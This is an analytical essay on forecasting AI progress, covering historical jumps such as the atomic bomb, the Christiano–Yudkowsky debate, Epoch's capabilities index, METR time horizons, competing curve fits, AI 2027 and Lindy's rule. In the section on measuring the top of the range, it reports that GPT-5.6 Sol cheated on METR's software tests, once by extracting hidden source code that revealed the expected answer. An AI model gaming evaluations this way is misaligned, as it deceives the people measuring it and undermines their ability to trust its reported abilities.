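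The bomb looks quite different in a chart of cost. AI Impacts compared the price of explosive power, in 2014 dollars for the equivalent of a ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, with a share of development costs | $111,000 |

The figures are rough, and those for conventional explosives exclude the cost of the rest of the bomb, but they provide no evidence that nuclear weapons were more cost-effective at first. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smooth on the measures people care about most, much as Shah argued.

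Yudkowsky had predicted this reply, and he was right that a chart of destruction per dollar is easy to produce. Cost is a reasonable measure because armies have budgets, but generals also care how many aircraft it takes to destroy a city, and that number fell from hundreds to one. A reader of Christiano's post proposed the time needed to destroy a target as a better measure than cost. An analyst in 1940 could have defended any of these measures, but only some of them would have shown a sudden jump.

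Christiano also roughly estimated that the atomic bomb was already competitive with firebombing on cost during the war, even including the Manhattan Project, and about ten times cheaper by 1950. He guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for one country to dominate the rest, a much shorter lead than any other technology would need. Another reader objected that the United States had such a lead, from July 1945 to August 1949, but could not have used it that way because it had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 and slow aircraft to carry them. On this account, even the most abrupt invention on record took years to change the balance of power, mainly because bombs are hard to manufacture. Software is easy to copy, so the same delay might not apply to AI.

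Grace points out that people who compare AI to the atomic bomb often confuse the leap in explosive power with a reactor crossing the threshold for a chain reaction. Yudkowsky's analogy concerns the reactor. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. It shows that nature sometimes contains such gaps, but it doesn't support the argument that self-improving AI would behave like a chain reaction.

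### Forecasts that growth would stop

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake, expecting a trend to change when it doesn't. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two examples. Birth rates in many countries kept falling at a steady pace while the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would slow. Solar power kept growing at about the same rate while official projections repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off. The essay attributes the solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the *World Energy Outlook* (WEO), the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA).

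Both bodies had an idea of what drove the trend, which gave them a reason to project a bend in the curve but did not indicate when it would come. In its 2004 projections, the UN assumed that fertility everywhere would eventually move towards 1.85 children per woman, so the line for a country already below that level had to turn upwards. The IEA's main scenario shows what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or announced, and the agency does not call it a forecast. If governments keep adding policies, a scenario of this kind will keep falling short.

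The error can be as large as the error from missing a jump. Suppose that yearly installations grow by 25% a year for 20 years and then stop growing. Any five-year forecast made in the first 15 years that assumes installations will stay level will be too low by a factor of three. A forecaster who always extends the trend will be right for most of that time but too high by a factor of three at the end. That late mistake may still cost a company more if it has just built factories to meet the forecast.

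Farmer and Lafond's model shows how much evidence a forecast of no change needs. If the drift continues, that forecast misses by μτ in addition to the future shocks, so its expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². Extending the trend gives K²τ + K²τ²/m. The flat forecast is therefore better only if

|μ| < K/√m,

however far ahead one looks. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year from 1980 to 2013. With 33 years of data, it would have made sense to predict a constant price only if prices typically strayed from their trend by more than about 57% a year. The calculation assumes that whatever drives the trend will keep working, so it can't rule out a turn. It does mean that someone who predicts one needs evidence about the driver, and that unease about how far the line has already gone is not enough.

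Farmer and Lafond report a related failure in nuclear power. For several decades, experts underestimated American costs by about a factor of three. Costs had mostly been rising, but experts kept expecting them to be lower than the record suggested.

The essay's examples were chosen because the forecasters were wrong, much as AI Impacts looked for trends that jumped, so they can't show how often a predicted levelling-off fails to happen. Some trends do level off as predicted. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, after several generations of engine had each reached a limit and been replaced by a better one. The essay argues that a good engineer could have worked out the last engine's limit, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next one. For trends that nobody understands that well, it uses Lindy's rule, which assumes that a process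 will last about as long again as it already has.

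## Whether progress in AI has been smooth

AI has a shorter record than shipbuilding or explosives, but parts of it are long enough to measure jumps in the same way. Christiano did this for AlphaGo, which he and Yudkowsky both cited as evidence for their own views.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, became much stronger. Christiano measured the programs' strength in stones, the head start that a Go player gives a weaker opponent. By his account, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, and one of those stones came from extra hardware. Four years at the usual rate would have added about as much. He put the Fan Hui version within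 one or two stones of the best human players, so he thought beating them did not require a large jump.

AlphaZero gained about another eight stones, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed three of these to computing power and estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He suspected that somebody had tried out measures of Go strength until one made the past look predictable, and going from strong amateur to top professional in four years struck him as an enormous leap. He preferred Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players into odds of winning. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 200 means about 3 to 1. Christiano answered that by a "stone" he already meant a fixed amount of Elo, about 230 points, but he redid the sum. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero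 stood about 3,200 points above the program of 2012, some five years later:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend.

He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and allowed for self-play's tendency to exaggerate a program's rating, which left 7 to 9 years. His final best guess was 10 years, which he agreed was much more than 5. AI Impacts would only just have counted 10 years as a jump.

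Before AlphaGo, Bostrom extrapolated almost the same trend and got the date badly wrong. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took only two years. Christiano's figures put the champion five to seven stones above the program of 2012. At the same rate of improvement, that gap would have closed between 2017 and 2019, only one to three years after the actual win. Most of Bostrom's error therefore came from misjudging how far the programs still had to go, which can't be determined from the slope of a trend.

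Yudkowsky also recalled that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Readers of the transcript found that on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put its chances at 65% and 64% respectively. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks. Yudkowsky may have been thinking of another source, but on these figures AlphaGo was the favourite. People had been surprised in January, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, and Yudkowsky said that most of his own surprise dated from then. Anyone who knew about that win could have predicted the match result, whereas Bostrom's extrapolation would have missed it by eight years.

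### EfficientZero

Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) resumed their talks that November and argued over a newer program, EfficientZero. It had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained its own program, MuZero, on 200 million frames, though MuZero also reached higher scores. Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero's result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of modern AI. He considered this area of research the closest to AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

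EfficientZero's average scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky called that ratio meaningless as a measure of the improvement and asked how many more frames an older program would need to match them. The writer Gwern guessed about four times as many. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher, but he accepted four for the sake of argument. He guessed that the best program had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after, so he didn't consider another fourfold gain extraordinary.

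His guesses of a fourfold gain and then a twofold gain amount to three doublings in two years, or 1.5 a year. A fourfold gain in the third year is two doublings, which would put EfficientZero about four months ahead of that trend. Even a tenfold gain would put it only 1.2 years ahead.

Christiano also thought that few people had been trying to build systems that learn from so little data. MuZero's designers had not aimed at this, and a small academic group held the record. EfficientZero combined MuZero's planning with that group's better way of predicting what would happen next in a game. If DeepMind had already made a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new team only a 10 to 20% chance of such progress.

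Yudkowsky replied that if this jump could be excused because the area was neglected, AGI might come from an equally neglected area. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expects the research that leads to transformative AI to be more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. He said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero's method proved crucial for robotics, where much larger and better-funded teams were already working.

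Yudkowsky then pointed out that if EfficientZero is weak evidence because nobody makes money from Atari, steady progress on other unprofitable benchmarks is also weak evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky had posted a graph of such benchmarks a few weeks before, as possible evidence for Christiano. Much AI research at the time did aim at records with no direct commercial value. Christiano answered that a single event to which he gave a 10% chance can't count for much. Yudkowsky would have to give such events higher odds without forecasting worse on all the occasions when progress was dull, and it takes many results to make that comparison.

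### An index of many benchmarks

The best collection of results is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Any one benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because it starts out too hard for every model and ends up too easy. But benchmarks overlap. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, and this links models that never took the same test. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

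score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

A model scores 50% where its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no dates, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

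Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score from December 2021 to December 2025. The score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% intervals, 6 to 11 and 13 to 18, do not overlap. In a later analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

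This second stretch is nearly straight. Thirteen reasoning models set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them were within 2.2 points of the fitted line, which is less than two months of progress. The line was fitted to these same models, so the next model was a better test. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The line gives 165.3 for that date, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8, and Epoch AI's page on the model lists it at 167, about six weeks ahead of the line.

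### Benchmarks that leap

GPT-6 Astra appears to be a large jump over earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September. These three scores are comparable. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test), but that harness used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

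Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose almost as abruptly. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so the early score was probably too low. But even if the same share of the Tier 4 problems had errors and the early model got no credit for any of them, its score on the sound problems would have been only about 9%, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

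Steady improvement can produce leaps like these on its own. Take three imaginary benchmarks with difficulties of 143, 153 and 163 and a slope of 0.5, and let capability rise by exactly 14 points a year:

| Months elapsed | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 139 | 146 | 153 | 160 | 167 |
| Score on the easy benchmark | 12% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Score on the middle benchmark | 0% | 3% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
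| Score on the hard benchmark | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 88% |

Someone who watched only the hard benchmark would see no progress for a year and then a jump from 1% to 88% the next year. Ho and colleagues warned about this in late 2025. They ranked FrontierMath Tier 4 among the hardest benchmarks but suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of such tests, because almost all the available scores were still in the flat part at the bottom of the curve.

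Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks less abrupt when the scores are converted back through the formula. The quantity α(C − D) equals the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the score. It was −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. It rose by about 4.5 in the first four months and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores from different companies' models are weak evidence, and a score of half a percent is hard to measure precisely. The scores are still consistent with a steep, steady climb, but they don't show why it was so steep. Perhaps the puzzles are all about equally hard, or perhaps models improved much faster at puzzles of this kind than at everything else.

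If it was the second, the index would hardly have changed. In a plain average of 38 benchmarks, one that went from 0.5% to 62.7% would add only 1.6 percentage points. The index isn't a plain average, but it too describes each model with a single number, so a sudden gain in one skill mostly shows up as a gap between the predicted and actual score on one test. Ho and colleagues found such gaps. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A smooth index therefore rules out broad sudden gains, but not a sudden gain in the one skill that turns out to matter. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about world output.

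### A bend or a break in 2024

Epoch AI's first analysis could not have found a jump in April 2024, because it forced the lines before and after the change to meet. It compared this bent line with a single straight one and got a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the record fits the bent line nearly six times as well after a penalty for its extra complexity. This is moderate evidence based on 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a curve that steepens gradually throughout, though it says in a note on the method that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint.

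Ho and colleagues looked for the change with a procedure meant to detect accelerations early. They found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast, just under their twofold threshold. In simulated data without any acceleration, the procedure raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so an alarm is at most 2.6 times as likely when an acceleration is real as when it isn't. Progress in 2026 is better evidence, because a temporary spurt would probably have faded by then.

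The timing is odd if reasoning models caused the change, since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, after the interval for the break had ended. This may be because the fit forces the lines before and after the break to meet. If the index did jump when reasoning models appeared, a bent line without a jump can fit it only by steepening too early. Epoch AI's later analysis avoids this by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the other, which had been rising by about 6 points a year. The gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, and the line for reasoning models then rises more than twice as fast. The jump may partly result from sorting the models afterwards, and developers probably put less work into non-reasoning models once they had something better.

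A nine-month jump is too small for AI Impacts to have listed. The change in slope matters more, especially for longer forecasts. It made little difference over a single year. Even the forecast that Ho and colleagues deliberately started at the worst possible moment, September 2024, was only slightly too low. But an error in the slope keeps growing. A forecast that extended the line of 8.3 points a year from April 2024 would have been about 14 points too low after two years, or 20 months of progress at the old rate. The trend had therefore broken for someone who used that line in 2023 to predict the AI of 2026, although a company planning its next year could treat the bend in 2024 as ordinary.

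Gradualists can point out that the new method came from a leading company in a crowded field and changed the pace without any leap that AI Impacts would count. This is close to what Christiano expected of important advances. But this one method more than doubled the pace, which counts against his expectation that progress would become less jumpy as the field grew.

People who expect surprises can say that no trend line drawn before September 2024 included reasoning models, and that analysts added the bend afterwards, as Yudkowsky said they always would. The arrival of reasoning models is weaker support for his larger claim. He had said it would count in his favour if AI had to wait for a new architecture, and it did not have to. Non-reasoning models kept improving at their old pace until at least February 2025, and reasoning models are the same kind of network trained in a new way.

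He did predict in 2021 that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing the best people at it. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath fit this prediction well, but they do little to settle the argument because Christiano also expected AI to make that kind of progress in years, rather than the decades it had taken in chess and Go.

The evidence so far about the pace of progress assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of capability. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI, compares the points to IQ points, where a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The ranking of the models is fairly secure, but the distances between them depend on the assumed S-curve. If index points above 130 were worth half as much, most of the acceleration would disappear. The essay adds that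 people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the models partly shape the scale used to measure them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* therefore looked at four measures, including a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which has a natural unit. The trend changed in the capabilities index and some of the other measures around the time reasoning models arrived, which makes it less likely that the scale alone produced the change.

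How long the faster pace will last depends on what caused it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that it is temporary, with a slowdown expected in 2026 or 2027. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for success. This training used so little computation at first that developers could multiply it many times over, but once it takes up a sizable part of their spending, it can grow only about as fast as their total budget. Todd asked whether progress had instead begun to accelerate in early 2026, and said that benchmark results curving upward would be the clearest sign. Up to September 2026, the index showed neither a slowdown nor an acceleration, and that year's record-setting models were all within two points of the line.

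## Which curve fits the data and how far it can be extended

Forecasters extrapolating AI progress mostly use METR's time horizon, because hours of human work are easier to interpret than points on an index. METR publishes its data, and people have fitted an exponential, an S-curve and several faster-than-exponential curves to the same few AI models. Some of these curves nearly coincide over the past data but give enormously different forecasts for 2030.

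### The two fits behind METR's trend

METR first fits a curve of success against task length to get each model's horizon. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizons for 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those for 50% success. A typical model with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, 20% of five-hour tasks.

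The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of leading models' horizons, plotted against release date. Its slope gives the doubling time. On METR's January 2026 tasks, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has a horizon of 214 minutes. That is 5.9 doublings in 877 days, or one every 148 days. The line through all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

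In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and published doubling times for three starting dates:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over two years, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 300 times |

The forecast depends heavily on the trend's starting date. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. Extended two years from there, the slowest line in the table reaches 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, while the fastest reaches about 1,600 hours, or nine months of full-time work.

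The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, which implies a doubling every 187 days, compared with 148 days on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Over two years, the ends of that interval give growth of 113 times and 23 times. This kind of slope error dominates long forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

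Errors in the horizons affect the trend less. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR usually averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

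The slope of the trend line is more secure than its height, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a log scale without tilting it. An error that grows as a percentage of task length would tilt it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, the measured times for those tasks are too short, and the true trend is steeper.

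### The top of the range

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee thinks the result made many people believe progress was accelerating, although it could have been a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

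The interval extends much further upward than downward because success on the hardest tasks shows only that a model is at least that good. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model's horizon depended on those five alone and they were all equally long, solving three instead of two would raise its success rate from 40% to 60% and multiply its horizon by about 2.6. That is as much as the horizon grows in four to six months at recent rates. METR therefore reported only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

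Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at the rate since 2023. The Decoder reports that METR considered none of the values reliable but did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals.

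In September, METR (2026) ran five separate tests on Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest in training a small language model and a task that involved rating conceptual arguments. The latest version of the horizon chart came out on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's assessment of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially but models were weaker where the work called for judgment.

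### A curve that levels off

METR considered an S-curve in its original paper and concluded that any inflection point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the University of Pennsylvania preprint that Hammond described as debunked on the day it appeared. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

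A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109 minutes. The curve should therefore level off at about twice these values, or around 200 minutes.

The plain sigmoid proved wrong within months, as later models went well past its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same older tasks, but its interval started at 110 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve. The interval for Opus 4.6 started at five hours, and Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours was nearly five times the ceiling. The switch to new tasks explains only a small part of the excess, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

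Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which has held up better. It divides AI's ability into what a base model can do and what training it to reason adds:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Here h is the time horizon, base and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted numbers. The fitted inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability, shortly after the first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models improved exponentially and then slowed, and gains from reasoning arrived just in time to keep the total growing. Growth would continue only if another breakthrough of the same size followed.

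The paper supports this with a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. If three technologies each grow at the same exponential rate until their inflection points, their product grows at three times that rate at first, about twice that rate after the first inflection, and about that rate after the second, then levels off after the third. A series of separate S-curves can therefore look like long exponential growth.

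The theorem explains how growth could fade, but not why METR's doubling times became shorter after 2024, because in its version the growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can speed up because it multiplies the base by 1 plus reasoning. While reasoning is close to zero, it makes almost no difference, but once it becomes large, it adds its own growth to that of the base.

The two-part model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so results from AI models released in early 2026 could not show which was right. Both forecasts were too low. A seven-month doubling time starting from Codex Max's 173 minutes gives about 4 hours for February 2026, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, and 6.4 hours for early July. METR still found exponential growth in November, which is evidence against a plateau beginning that summer, but this growth covers only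 a few months of the period in which the two forecasts differ.

### Minutes or doublings

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured horizons. The square root gives a typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
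| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The plain sigmoid seems to win easily, but the scoring favours it. METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizon itself, which is also what the table measures. The two methods give very different weights to the same mistakes:

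| Model | Measured horizon | A curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 173 minutes | 138 minutes | 1,225 | 0.1 |

Missing Codex Max's horizon by 20% counts about 40 times as much as missing GPT-4's by a factor of two if error is measured in minutes, but only about a tenth as much if it is measured in doublings. Models from before 2024 all had short horizons, so they have little effect on a fit in minutes. The fit depends mainly on the last year or so, when horizons rose by similar numbers of minutes from one model to the next. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the fit puts the inflection point in that period.

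Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. METR's interval for GPT-4 on the old tasks ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and its interval for Codex Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Each extends about a factor of two either side of the estimate. The sigmoid typically missed by five minutes, a far closer fit than the measurements justify, which suggests that it was fitting noise.

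The last row of the table also shows that the errors depend on how each curve was fitted. When γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials turns into METR's exponential, so it could hardly do worse than METR's curve if both were fitted by the same standard. Yet its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues had fitted it to AI models' success rates on individual tasks, so much of the difference must come from the fitting method.

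They acknowledge most of this, saying that the comparison is not fair, that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also say that multiplying base ability by reasoning ability still needs substantial work to validate. They think continued exponential growth is plausible and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

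Progress on the old tasks had slowed a little. The horizon took about 250 days to double from o3 to Codex Max, compared with 196 days over the whole record. But part of that slowdown came from the tasks themselves. Between o3 and GPT-5, the doubling time was about 200 days on the old tasks and 137 days on the new ones.

Even a sigmoid that fits early data well can't reliably locate the ceiling, because sigmoids start like exponentials. Doubling a sigmoid's ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Anyone who forecasts a particular ceiling from early data therefore needs a reason from outside the chart.

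### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". Its forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In the central case, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then

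4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought it would need ten years. The curve makes their disagreement much less important:

| Horizon to reach | Months with a constant doubling time | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
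|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years of work | 103 | 41 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 |

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code. His main complaint was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on the first doubling time and the 10% speedup per doubling, but not on how capable AI is at the start. Even an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would pass every threshold within 45 months. The model used exactly 10% in every simulation, although at 5% the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 20% after less than two years. METR's researchers had left such curves out of their paper partly because nobody could say whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% faster.

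Titotal then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data. The first was the type used in AI 2027, with its parameters refitted. The second curved upward on a logarithmic scale but never reached an infinite horizon. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted the 11 data points about equally well. By 2030, the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

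Titotal also found the arguments for acceleration weak. The forecasters suggested, for instance, that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He doubted this was true of language models, which have many more examples of short tasks to learn from. The forecasters' model also included a separate speed-up for AI's help with research, so even its "exponential" curve grew faster than an exponential.

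Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He agreed to remove one argument for acceleration and agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's output. A newer version of the model allowed for uncertainty about how much faster each doubling becomes. Lifland still disagreed with titotal about method. The forecasters also said they preferred a second model in which the curve mattered less, but titotal replied that this model reused the same curve for part of its path.

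A formula that eventually gives an infinite value can still be a good approximation up to the threshold where the forecaster stops using it. The more serious problem is that the 10% figure largely determined the date, and the data could not establish that figure. METR's doubling times do get shorter as the starting date gets later, but this would happen either on an accelerating curve or if progress had changed pace only once, when reasoning models arrived. The doubling time must keep shrinking only if the curve is accelerating.

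The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a METR investigation published on 5 November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If time horizons followed the same pattern, a doubling that used to take four months would take about two. But this is one company's progress on its own version of the index, and Epoch AI's index of the best public models showed no such acceleration up to September. One more change of pace is also not enough to show that every doubling will be faster than the last.

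### Lindy's rule

Lindy's rule, which Scott Alexander uses in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* for trends that nobody understands well, needs no choice of curve. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t).

The formula follows from assuming that people observe the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted T years so far and u is the share of its life that has passed, its whole life is T/u years. The assumption makes every value of u from 0 to 1 equally likely. The trend ends within t more years if T/u is less than T + t, which means u is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t).

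Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If T is instead 2, because the faster pace began in 2024, the chance is 50%:

| Chance that the trend ends within | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend dated from 2019 | 13% | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| Trend dated from 2024 | 33% | 50% | 71% | 83% |

The first row is about whether AI will keep improving exponentially at any similar rate, and the second is about whether it will keep its present pace. Alexander also describes the rule as predicting when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since it last did. By that description, the second row is the right one for extending METR's line since 2024.

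The chance that a trend T years old will last at least t more years is T/(T + t). This is 50% when t equals T, so the median remaining life is T. Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median, not the mean. The chance of survival falls so slowly as t grows that the mean is infinite. The mean is therefore useless for planning, and a forecaster should give the probability that the trend will last until a particular date.

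The rule also implies that a forecaster can extend a trend with 80% confidence by only a quarter of its past length, which is 21 months for a seven-year trend and six months for a two-year trend. Alexander uses the rule to put the burden of proof on people who predict that AI will stall. People who extend the trend by ten years bear a similar burden, because under the rule even the seven-year trend has a 59% chance of ending within that time.

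The rule assumes that we ask about a trend at a random moment in its life. This is doubtful, since people tend to ask when a trend's growth has become spectacular or its costs alarming. The rule also doesn't indicate whether a trend will bend upward or downward. It is a starting point for someone who knows only the trend's age, and any firm knowledge about a limit should override it.

### A line that has to bend

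Anthropic's revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, doubling every 4.4 months. METR's time horizon has had almost the same doubling time since 2023, but the two trends face different kinds of limits.

A time horizon has no obvious maximum, but it becomes harder to measure as it grows. If it kept doubling every 131 days from 16 hours, it would pass 80,000 hours, about a 40-year career, in a little over four years. No single person could finish a task that long, so METR could not time someone doing it.

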